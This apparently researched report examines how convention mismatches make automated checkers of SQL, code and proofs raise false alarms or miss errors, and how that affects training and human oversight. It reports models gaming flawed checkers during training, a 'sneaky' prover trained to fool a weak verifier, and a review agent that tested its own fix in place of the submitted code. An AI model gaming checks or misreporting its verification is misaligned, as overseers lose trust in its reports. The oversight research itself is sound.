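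The first category is closest to convention mismatch. The fourth resembles the midpoint problem, because its counterexample uses data that a real database wouldn't contain. In 27 distinct cases, the results differed only in duplicates or row order, and the reviewer didn't label any of those answers wrong. These labels are less reliable than the expert judgments, because the experts tested only the label for faulty references.

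Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, measured the effect of conventions more directly. They looked for BIRD questions where a different treatment of ties, counting or table joins would change the answer. Two of them confirmed that the alternative was a valid reading of 79 questions. Two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and two GPT-6 models (Sol and Luna) answered these questions. BIRD's grading marked 236 answers wrong, but 99 of those (42%) matched the alternative reading. Accepting both readings raised accuracy from 25% to 57%.

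The 42% probably overestimates convention mismatch, because some reference queries look wrong. For "Who is the tallest superhero?", two heroes tie, and naming one or both is defensible. But only 89 banned cards have a white border, and the reference query for that count returns 258, the number of rows after joining two tables. An answer of 89 matches the alternative reading, but few people would call 258 a legitimate answer.

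The researchers also selected these questions because a choice affected the answer. The 99 answers would add only about 1.6 percentage points to average accuracy across all of BIRD's roughly 1,530 development questions.

Different authors also follow different conventions. When a question asks for the largest or smallest item without mentioning ties, the references written for BIRD and Spider, another benchmark, return a single row more than 90% of the time. In two older collections that Spider imported, only 21 of 247 references do. A system that always returned one row on such questions would therefore do well on one part of Spider and badly on another.

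Correcting the benchmarks would remove some false alarms, but corrections can introduce new errors. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examined a round of fixes to a newer version of Spider and found new errors in six examples.

### Language models as judges of equivalence

Language models can compare programs without running them, but the models tested in early 2025 often rejected equivalent pairs. Li and colleagues gave 17 models the program pairs described earlier, along with the definition of equivalence for each pair. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 78.0% of its verdicts correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

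It rejected equivalent programs far more often than it accepted inequivalent ones. For graphics-processor programs, it rejected 72.5% of the equivalent pairs and accepted 9.5% of the inequivalent ones. For assembly code, the figures were 30.5% and 0.5%. Li and colleagues attribute the bias to heavy restructuring, which makes equivalent programs look very different.

Most of these false alarms probably weren't convention mismatches, because the models had been told which definition to use. But a model could still have ignored the instruction to disregard rounding errors, and the totals wouldn't show it.

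o3-mini could also make the opposite mistake after a small edit. It correctly judged two graphics-processor programs equivalent, but gave the same verdict after the researchers removed an instruction that made parallel tasks wait for one another. Without that instruction, one task could read data before another had finished writing it. The model changed its verdict only after a hint about the missing instruction.

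Newer models still vary widely in how often they reject correct work. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, describes a 2026 test in which 12 current models reviewed correct and buggy versions of hardware designs. Each rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct versions, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

### False alarms in AI code review

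A code reviewer compares a program with a written requirement rather than with another program. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that language models frequently rejected correct code, especially when asked to explain their verdict and propose a fix. With that prompt, the five models they tested rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct.

In November 2026, Farrag repeated the study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. The measured false-alarm rate was much lower, and it fell further as Farrag corrected the labels:

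| Programs treated as correct | Rejected, verdict only | Rejected, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Those labelled correct in the original study | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Those that passed a label audit, mostly based on stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Those with no known defect, except at numeric limits | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| Those with no known defect | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first row covers only Python and uses a different averaging method, while the other rows also include Java. The original study's labels were faulty because, for one of its three benchmarks, the released code defined tests but never ran them.

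Farrag also re-examined the 135 "correct" programs that at least one model had rejected with the explain-and-fix prompt. Most of these apparent false alarms involved programs that turned out to have real defects (77). Another 29 programs had ambiguous requirements, Farrag found no defect in 23, and the remaining six kept their earlier classification.

The last two rows of the table show how a convention about input range affects the false-alarm rate. Some programs fail only at numeric limits, for example when a Java integer overflows. With the longer prompt, the false-alarm rate is 8.7% if those programs count as correct and 5.9% if they count as defective, although the models' verdicts are the same. Both rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched mainly for defects in rejected programs and may have missed faulty ones among those the models accepted.

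Farrag estimates that if ten in every 100 submissions were buggy, about 35% of the rejections at the 5.9% rate would concern correct code.

Reviewing real software changes is harder than reviewing short functions. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested reviews of pull requests (changes that a developer proposes to a project) and found that some set-ups produced more than seven false alarms per request. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared five models and reported an F1 score of 0.847 on synthetic changes but 0.066 on real ones. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that review agents designed to catch every problem also produced many spurious reports. None of these results separates convention mismatch from other causes.

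Models are more useful for filtering warnings from static analysers, which look for suspicious code without running it. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method classified 93% to 94% of warnings correctly on an industrial dataset. Most of those warnings involved only short pieces of code. A filter also can't find bugs that the analyser missed.

### What other fields can borrow

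Code checking has written rules, and people can correct the unclear ones. Once LLVM's developers add a rule for poison to the manual, they don't need to settle the question again for every alarm. Mathematicians can do something similar within a paper by defining their notation, but no single manual covers all of mathematics.

Programmers can also write preconditions next to the code, such as 0 ≤ a ≤ b or "this column can't contain NULL", so that a tool can exclude inputs that break them. Similarly, a mathematician can state "for sufficiently large n" in a theorem instead of leaving the reader to assume it.

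Many alarms about code come with a counterexample that anyone can run, and a counterexample can sometimes settle an alarm about a proof or paper too. Klopfenstein and colleagues used a real database system to run the queries on each database their solver found, and discarded the 4% to 7% on which the queries returned the same result. Running a counterexample confirms that two programs differ on that input, but someone still has to decide whether the input is allowed.

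The test must also run the program as submitted. Farrag let a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra run the Python programs it was reviewing. The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and tested only the fix. A successful run showed that the fix worked, but not that the original program had been wrong.

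## How do conventions hide real errors?

A checker that knows several conventions can pass a false line because it would be true under another convention. It can also excuse a slip as an unusual choice of convention, or correct the slip while translating the work into a formal language. There seem to be no figures for how often the first two happen. Two studies from 2026 measure corrections made in translation, but they count errors of every kind, not just those involving conventions.

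### Formulas from different books

The Fourier example from the start of this report shows how two correct formulas can combine into a false one. Suppose an author wants the squared norm of the derivative f′, written ‖f′‖², in terms of the transform of f. With ordinary frequency, the transform of f′ is 2πiξF(ξ), and a function and its transform have equal squared norms. With angular frequency, the transform of f′ is iωG(ω), and the norm rule needs a factor of 1/(2π). The two conventions give:

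‖f′‖² = ∫ 4π²ξ²|F(ξ)|² dξ

‖f′‖² = (1/2π) ∫ ω²|G(ω)|² dω

Both are correct, and substituting ω = 2πξ turns the second into the first. But an author could take the derivative rule from a physics book that uses angular frequency and the norm rule from an analysis book that uses ordinary frequency. The proof would then read:

1. Let G(ω) = ∫ f(x) exp(−iωx) dx.
2. The transform of f′ is iωG(ω).
3. A function and its transform have equal squared norms.
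4. Therefore ‖f′‖² = ∫ ω²|G(ω)|² dω.

The last line is missing the factor 1/(2π). For f(x) = exp(−πx²), the true value of ‖f′‖² is π/√2, or about 2.22, but line 4 gives about 13.96.

A checker that accepts any line matching some textbook would pass all four, including the false conclusion, because a third common definition uses angular frequency but puts 1/√(2π) in front of the integral. The table shows which lines are correct under each definition.

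| Line | Ordinary frequency | Angular frequency | Angular frequency with 1/√(2π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition of G | No | Yes | No |
| 2. Derivative rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Equal norms | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4. Conclusion | No | No | Yes |

Every line is correct under at least one definition, but no definition makes all four correct.

Only line 1 reveals the mistake. A checker given an excerpt without it would see three lines that agree with the third definition, so it would have no grounds to object. Working out the author's convention from the other formulas, as Cook does with textbooks, would lead to the wrong definition here. One more formula could settle whether the author meant the third definition. For example, G(0) = ∫ f(x) dx would rule it out, because the third definition gives 1/√(2π) times that integral.

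The lost factor matters when an author uses line 4 to find the exact constant in an inequality, because the constant will be wrong. Line 4 is still enough to show that ‖f′‖² is finite, since multiplying a finite number by 2π leaves it finite.

Published counts of missed errors don't show how common this is. Kong and colleagues classified the invalid proofs that two models had passed, and found "reasoning errors" in 74 of 112 for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 152 of 251 for Intern-S2-Preview-35B. That category covers logical leaps, circular arguments, false claims and computational mistakes. An error from mixing Fourier conventions would probably belong in it, but so would many errors unrelated to conventions.

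### Excusing a slip as a convention

A checker that tolerates unusual notation will raise fewer false alarms, but it may also accept real errors. The shortest-perimeter proof in VerifierBench doesn't show that a shortest curve exists, and it also contains a sign error that a tolerant checker could easily mistake for a difference in convention.

The slip concerns signed curvature, written κ, which measures how quickly a curve turns. By the usual convention, it is positive where the curve turns left. Imagine moving along the curve at unit speed. If T is the direction of travel and N is an arrow of length 1 pointing to the left of it, then T changes at the rate

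T′ = κN

The proof instead defines N as (ẏ, −ẋ), where ẋ and ẏ are the components of T. This N points to the right of T. For example, someone travelling east has T = (1, 0) and N = (0, −1), which points south. With this N, the formula should be T′ = −κN.

An earlier step showed that T′ = λN for some constant λ. The proof compares this with the formula for a left-pointing N and concludes that κ = λ, but the correct result is κ = −λ.

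Checking a circle of radius R confirms that the sign is wrong. The proof uses the condition that small changes to the curve leave L + λ(A − A₀) unchanged to first order, where L is the perimeter, A the area and A₀ the required area. For a circle, L = 2πR and A = πR², so differentiating with respect to R gives 2π + 2πRλ = 0, or λ = −1/R. But a circle traced anticlockwise always turns left, so its curvature is +1/R.

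The proof only needs the curvature to be constant. If λ is constant, so is −λ, and the curve is a circle either way. The expert annotator therefore marked the slip as recoverable. The annotation guide gives "local sign-convention issues" as an example of that category.

The same slip could have invalidated a different proof. The total signed curvature of a simple closed curve traced anticlockwise is 2π, so if its curvature κ is constant, its length L satisfies κL = 2π. Combining this with κ = λ = −1/R would give a perimeter of −2πR.

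The proof cites T′ = κN as a standard result, the Frenet formula in the plane, but applies it to a different N from the one the standard result uses. The step would have been correct if the proof had defined κ by this equation. That definition would count right turns as positive, which is a legitimate convention. A charitable checker might assume that the author was using it, but would then be supplying a definition that the author never gave.

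A checker can also give the slip too much weight. Kong and colleagues had their experts review each proof in full instead of stopping at the first mistake, because the earliest mistake isn't always the one that invalidates the argument. A checker that stopped at the sign slip would correctly reject this proof, but the proof would still lack an argument that a shortest curve exists after its author fixed the sign. The benchmark gives three quarters of the credit to a checker that finds the missing argument but overlooks the slip, and half to one that finds only the slip.

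### A test for consistency

Later lines of a proof can rely on earlier ones only if the symbols keep their meaning. In the Fourier example, the derivative rule is true of the author's transform but the norm rule is true of other transforms, so combining them proves nothing about the author's transform.

An unusual convention is not an error if it is applied consistently, but changing convention partway through without saying so is. To test for such a change, a checker can list the conventions that make each line true and look for one that is on every list and agrees with the author's definitions. The Fourier proof fails this test, as the table shows. The curvature proof also fails, because its definition of N and its formula for κ require arrows pointing in opposite directions. The paper that used Z for a vector of probabilities, which the GPT-5 checker wrongly faulted, would pass if it kept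 to that definition throughout.

The test has some limits:

- Authors can switch conventions openly if they convert the formulas.
- The checker must include the theorem itself among the lines. A proof that consistently starts the natural numbers at 1 doesn't establish a theorem that also covers 0.
- Failing the test shows that there is a mistake, but not how serious it is. That depends on whether the argument later uses the affected sign or factor.

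### The sign error behind three withdrawn papers

An inconsistent sign had much worse consequences in OpenAI's release of mathematics papers. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI published the papers on October 6 and announced the next day that it was withdrawing three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used.

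In the change history of its public code repository, OpenAI explained why it withdrew three AI mathematics papers. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *刚刚，OpenAI撤回了三篇AI数学论文，竟是因为符号写错了* (2026), relays that explanation. All three papers concerned the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry. At a key point, the first paper gave a geometric operation the sign +1, but under the paper's own convention the sign should have been −1.

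With the correct sign, a count in the argument no longer cancels to zero. The paper relied on a classical theorem that applies only when that count is zero, so the rest of the construction is unsupported. The curvature proof could still hold with a wrong sign because it needed only a constant, but this argument needed an exact cancellation. OpenAI stressed that it was withdrawing the proofs and that the theorems might still be true.

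This involved a convention, but it was a real error rather than a convention mismatch, because the sign was wrong by the paper's own standard. The paper therefore fails the consistency test. A checker familiar with another source in which the sign is +1 could have missed the error, but the report by 机器之心 doesn't indicate that this happened. According to the report, OpenAI didn't say who found the mistake. The paper was dated September 18, so the error had gone uncorrected for almost three weeks before the release.

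Writing the argument in Lean would probably have exposed the problem. None of the three papers came with Lean code, as Buzzard points out on Xena. A formal version would have had to define the sign once and then prove that the count was zero. With the sign defined as the paper intended, no such proof would exist. But this check works only if the translation into Lean preserves the author's mistakes.

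### Errors that disappear in translation

If a translator corrects a mistake while converting a proof to Lean, the proof assistant accepts a claim that the author didn't make. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a system that checks students' proofs. Language models translate each step of a student's ordinary-language proof into a Lean statement and try to prove it. The student then sees which steps passed, with an explanation in English.

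Guo and colleagues ran the system in an undergraduate linear algebra course and analysed 23 individual sessions, in which students submitted 137 proofs. Experts compared the students' steps with the Lean versions:

| Student's step | Steps | Unfaithful translations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 (1.7%) |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 (18.8%) |

The system was about 11 times as likely to change the meaning of an incorrect step as of a correct one. In 12 cases, it fixed a student's small mistake, such as a missing transpose (swapping a matrix's rows and columns). In others, it replaced a vague or trivial step with a stronger claim.

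The repairs happened because Lean won't accept some mistakes even as false statements. Suppose A has three rows and two columns, and a student writes

‖Ax‖² = xᵀAAx

The right side should be xᵀAᵀAx. In Lean, a matrix's type includes its dimensions, and a matrix with three rows and two columns can't be multiplied by itself. Lean therefore rejects the student's equation as meaningless rather than false. The system treats this as a failed translation and tries again, using Lean's error message, until it has a statement that Lean can read. Putting the transpose back is an easy way to get one. The translator was instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when the step was wrong, but the retry loop encouraged it to correct the step. If A were square, the student's equation would be meaningful but false in general, so a faithful translation would be possible.

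A repaired step doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict on the whole proof. The system rarely passed a proof that was incorrect or incomplete. It was more likely to reject a fully correct proof, marking 11 of the 56 as containing an error.

Unstated conventions caused some of these false alarms. For example, a student might write a matrix P as a product UΣV without giving the dimensions of the three factors, as people often do. The system could then treat U, Σ and V as ordinary numbers and fail to prove the step. It rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps it had translated faithfully (4%). The researchers name missing types and dimensions as one of two main causes, but they don't say how many of the 40 rejections this explains. The other main cause was that the prover couldn't handle unexpected but valid steps.

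### Do translators preserve false steps?

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested this on a larger scale, with eight translation systems. Their method has four steps:

1. Take 12,784 reasoning steps from machine-written solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors.
2. Have GPT-5.2 make a small change to each step so that it becomes false.
3. Have each system translate the original and altered steps into Lean.
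4. Use an automatic prover to try to prove or disprove every translation.

If the prover proves the translation of a false step, the translator must have changed the step's meaning. Cornish and colleagues call this "silent correction". The inference can be wrong because a few altered steps may still have been true. On average, three language models judged 97.8% of the alterations effective.

The four small models trained specifically to translate mathematics into Lean all had high rates of silent correction. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, also had the highest rate overall. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean proofs. A translator that fixes small mistakes may even help someone who wants a proof of a true theorem, but it hides errors from someone who wants to know whether a step is right.

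The other four systems, the general-purpose models Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen Plus and GPT-5.2, corrected false steps much less often. They are also much larger than the specialised models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training.

An unstated convention can make a false step provable. In one example, a step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, and the researchers changed the number 45 in it to 51. A mathematician would take x to be a real number, about 1.46, which makes the altered step false. Kimina, one of the specialised translators, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and Lean accepts any conclusion from it. Kimina correctly made x a real number when it translated the original step.

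Here the translator changed the domain of x, which the step had left unstated. This made the arithmetic mistake irrelevant without repairing it. Cornish and colleagues also count this as silent correction, but their totals don't show how many cases involved a convention.

They also repeated the test on the specialised models with simpler alterations, such as changing a number or swapping an operator by a fixed rule. Goedel's translations of altered steps were then provable 9 to 11 percentage points more often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think simple errors are easier for a strong model to spot and correct. But a fixed rule can also leave a step true, for instance by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", so some of the increase may not come from correction.

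The test can miss other changes in meaning. A translator could turn every false step into the same false statement, such as 0 = 1, and the test would count no silent corrections. The prover also fails to settle some translations, and the test doesn't count these as silent corrections even if the translator changed the meaning.

People can catch some of these changes if they see what the translator produced. In LeanSide, a model turns each Lean statement back into English without seeing the student's proof, so a restored transpose appears in the text the student reads. Students who were asked whether the English versions matched what they had meant agreed with experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps and 87% of the faithful ones, so they noticed most of the changes but also objected to some accurate translations.

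## What do false alarms do to training and human oversight?

Random false alarms mostly slow a model's training, but if they fall on one convention, the model learns to write in another. Researchers measured both effects in 2025 and 2026, mainly using differences in format rather than deeper mathematical conventions. The effect on people who supervise AI systems is mostly inferred from studies of other kinds of alarm.

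### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. When the task has a checkable answer, the score can come straight from a checker, which gives 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
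2. The checker gives each answer a 1 or a 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes four correct answers to one problem, two giving a range as the interval (−∞, −5) and two as the inequality k < −5. A checker that accepts both forms scores all four answers 1, so every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. A checker that recognises only intervals scores the intervals 1 and the inequalities 0. Subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, both 0.5, gives advantages of +1 for the intervals and −1 for the inequalities, so the update pushes the model toward intervals. If all four answers had been inequalities, this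 checker would have scored them all 0, and the group would have produced no update even though the model had solved the problem.

Random errors weaken the training signal without favouring a style. If a checker rejects 15% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.05. The difference, 0.80, is the fraction of the original signal that remains. Theory predicts that learning slows when this difference is positive, stops at zero and reverses below zero, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that experiments on code generation match this prediction. In one study it covers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 even when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, so the formula doesn't predict every outcome.

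### Two equally correct styles

A calculation with invented figures shows how a preference for one style builds up. A model starts by writing half its proofs in style A and half in style B, and every proof is correct. The checker accepts 95% of the A proofs and 75% of the B proofs. In each round, the model trains only on accepted proofs and then reproduces their mix of styles exactly.

| Rounds of training | Proofs in style A | Proofs the checker accepts |
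|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 85% |
| 1 | 56% | 86% |
| 2 | 62% | 87% |
| 3 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 | 72% | 89% |
| 5 | 77% | 90% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of A proofs to B proofs by 95/75, or about 1.27. After ten rounds, A's share would be 91%. If the checker instead rejected 15% of each style at random, the shares would stay at 50% and the only loss would be the discarded proofs.

In the last column, the acceptance rate rises by five percentage points. Anyone monitoring the training could mistake this for better mathematics, even though every proof was correct from the start.

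Errors can spread in the same way. If the checker accepted 80% of style A proofs with a particular flaw, those proofs would become more common relative to correct proofs in style B. Real training is more complicated. Many algorithms, such as GRPO, also learn from rejected answers. Some penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which should limit the drift.

### Style drift in experiments

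In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built specific errors into an otherwise perfect checker and used it to train two models to add and subtract decimals. The table shows how often each trained model solved a new problem on a single try.

| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
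| Rejects correct answers that use LaTeX's display-equation bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that don't use it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the checker rejected the bracket, the models stopped using it and then learned the arithmetic almost as well as before. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Both models found ways to pass the check that had nothing to do with arithmetic. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language-detection program.

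Egashira and colleagues conclude that when false alarms are tied to a style, they delay training much as random noise does. The table mostly supports this, but OLMo ended nine points lower when the checker required the bracket, so the harm isn't always temporary. A model also can't learn to avoid rejection if it has no acceptable alternative. For example, a checker that rejected every answer in one branch of mathematics would leave the model with nothing to learn from in that branch.

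The 10% tolerance shows how a convention can make a checker miss errors during training. A tolerance that suits physical measurements is wrong for exact sums. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so training did little to reward greater precision. A tolerance on only one side of the right answer accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to even worse results, especially for OLMo, so the initial error rate was a poor predictor of the harm.

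The researchers measured style drift, but they chose the errors themselves and used a single arithmetic task. They saw a similar pattern with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. It is an inference that a model trained by a proof checker would drift toward, say, ordinary frequency in its Fourier transforms.

### Graders that reject equivalent answers

Real answer checkers also reject correct answers because of how they are written. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was a false alarm. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the four rates are based on somewhat different sets of rewrites. Two settings of the same software library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs they checked.

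Most of these failures were trivial. In one of those settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the false alarms, and a full stop after a correct answer could trigger one. Few people would call that a convention mismatch, but Xin separately reports cases that are closer, where the checkers behave as designed but their designs differ. Acceptance of answers in scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the checker. One checker treated numbers within 0.01% of each other as equal, so it rejected 1,001 when the answer was 1,000 but accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000.

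In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that checkers based on fixed rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average. Such a checker can fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or "3 hours" with "180 minutes". The rejection rate was higher for stronger models, which solved harder problems and gave answers in more varied forms. On a set of general science questions, a rule-based checker recognised fewer than 60% of correct answers.

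*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined about 226,000 answers that another rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these rejections were false alarms, although the paper's abstract presents that figure as a share of all the model's answers. Differences in language were the most common cause, followed by formatting and then notation, such as intervals versus inequalities.

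The 38.5% figure itself depends on conventions. The paper's examples of wrongly rejected answers include 85.71 for 600/7, 1.3% for 1.27%, and 18.8 for 18.8°. A teacher who wanted an exact value could reasonably reject the first, and an angle of 18.8 with no unit would normally mean radians. The researchers checked 200 of the supposed false alarms by hand and agreed with all but one, but someone with stricter rules about rounding and units would have counted fewer false alarms.

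### Does repairing false alarms improve training?

Fixing false alarms helps, but how much depends on how researchers measure the benefit. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier marked every answer wrong on 50% of the problems, while language-model judges did so on 35%. The model had therefore solved 15% of the problems at least once without receiving any reward.

Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck answers that Prime Verifier rejected. With TinyV, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from one test of questions with hard-to-check answers, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The average on the other three tests rose by only 0.2 points, though it rose by 1.6 points for a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

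Those three tests may understate the benefit because Prime Verifier graded them, so a model that had learned to write answers in the forms Prime Verifier accepts kept that advantage. But the effect would probably be smaller with ordinary training data, because the researchers chose training questions that had already produced false alarms.

A more flexible checker can also be easier to fool. Huang and colleagues let a small language model review answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which raised the trained model's average accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then fine-tuned a reviewer that was better at judging a fixed set of answers. But the model in training found patterns that the new reviewer wrongly accepted, and the trained model's best accuracy was 55.6%. Reducing false alarms on a fixed test therefore doesn't guarantee a better training signal.

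### Training a checker on mostly flawed proofs

A checker can also learn to raise false alarms from its training data. Kong and colleagues trained a proof checker, starting from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, and tested it at each stage on 94 held-out proofs from VerifierBench.

| Stage of training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
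| Reward for the right verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| Extra expert labels | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |

The extra labels made the checker better at catching errors but much worse at accepting correct work. Kong and colleagues had asked experts to label difficult, error-prone proofs, so most of the new examples were flawed. To balance them, they had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the results as examples of correct work. Acceptance of valid proofs rose by nearly 25 points, while the checker lost less than three points on invalid ones. (The final system also runs the checker eight times and accepts a proof only if every run does.)

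The scoring rule helps explain the drop. During training, a correct acceptance gets 1 point, a wrong verdict gets 0, and rejecting a flawed proof for a poor reason gets 0.5. If a fraction p of the training proofs are flawed, a checker that can't tell good proofs from bad ones averages 1 − p by always accepting and p/2 by always rejecting with poor reasons. Always rejecting scores higher once p exceeds two thirds. This threshold is calculated from the published rule, and Kong and colleagues don't give p for each stage.

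The change from 56.8% to 81.4% is too large to dismiss as noise, even with only 94 proofs, but the difference between 76.1% and 81.4% could easily be chance. None of the figures counts false alarms about conventions separately. The training labels do follow some rules about conventions, such as giving a checker no reward for passing a proof whose only error is in notation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 also had to approve each repaired proof. If those models tend to reject a particular convention, proofs written in it may never be used to train the new checker as examples of correct work.

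The proof checkers trained by Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that part of what a checker learns is specific to the way its training proofs are written. Training improved their smallest checker by 5.2 points on the original test proofs, but on the restyled versions described earlier it improved by 3.3 points for textbook style, 2.5 for research articles and 1.5 for forum posts. Variety in the training data may help. Removing the variety in how the proofs were generated cut accuracy by 6.9 points, although it also removed two thirds of the data.

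### Critiques as an aid to supervisors

As AI systems take on harder work, people have to supervise more results that they can't fully check themselves. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. Most proposed solutions use AI to help the supervisor, so the AI's false alarms reach the supervisor too.

In one approach, a model writes a critique for a person to read. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described an early version, CriticGPT, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They asked people to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them, then trained a model to find such bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

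CriticGPT also invented problems. When the researchers adjusted how thoroughly it searched, the settings that found more real bugs also produced more imaginary ones and more nitpicks. People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as the model did alone but reported fewer invented problems, so they were filtering out some of its mistakes.

A written critique can help its reader recognise a convention mismatch. Someone who reads "The right side needs a factor of 1/(2π)" may think to check how the Fourier transform was defined, which a bare verdict of "incorrect" would not prompt. This works only if the critique mentions the factor and the reader knows that conventions differ. The CriticGPT study measured invented problems and nitpicks, and a convention mismatch could have counted as either.

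Later tests show that a correct verdict often comes with the wrong explanation. On VerifierBench, GPT-5.5-xhigh's score for rejecting invalid proofs fell from 73.3 to 55.1 out of 100 when its reasons also had to match the experts'. An author could therefore answer a mistaken objection about notation and assume that the proof is sound, when the real error is somewhere else. That risk is an inference from the scores, since the benchmark doesn't include authors replying to critiques.

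### Prover-verifier games

Another approach trains a model to write work that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tested it on school-level mathematics:

1. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions in two roles. The "helpful" prover tries to write correct solutions that convince the checker, and the "sneaky" prover tries to write convincing wrong ones.
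2. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones.
3. The prover trains again, with a reward for convincing the improved verifier.
4. The process repeats.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore made correct work easier for people to check, but it also reduced the number of problems the prover solved.

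This game deliberately produces style drift, because it trains the prover to write in whatever way convinces the verifier. That is useful if the verifier shares its readers' conventions. If it doesn't, training rewards the prover for switching to the verifier's conventions, and no one would see a dispute. The verifier returns only a score, so the prover can't learn from it that the same argument would pass under another definition. A sneaky prover might also learn to mix conventions, as in the earlier Fourier proof, where each line matched some textbook but the conclusion was false. The study didn't measure either effect, and school-level problems offer little room for them.

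### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found mixed results on tasks where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge to quote, including mathematics.

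In a debate, one model can defend the author's convention. If its opponent argues that an equation lacks a factor of 1/(2π), the model can quote the line that defines the transform, and even a judge who knows little about Fourier analysis can see that the line answers the objection. Debaters in the story experiment could similarly support their claims with quotations.

Debate works less well when the text never states its convention. Neither debater can then quote a line that settles the dispute, but the judge still has to name a winner. The accurate verdict is conditional, because the claim is right under one convention and wrong under another, so neither debater wins. A debate could allow this verdict as a third outcome, but debaters might then use it to excuse real errors. There seem to be no experiments that test whether judges can tell a real difference in convention from such an excuse.

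### How people respond after many false alarms

Studies of other warning systems suggest that people discount a checker that is often wrong. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were genuine. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine. If readers treated a proof checker's reports this way, and only one in six was real, they would follow up about one in six. Unless they could guess which reports were real, they would miss about five in six of the real errors the checker had found.

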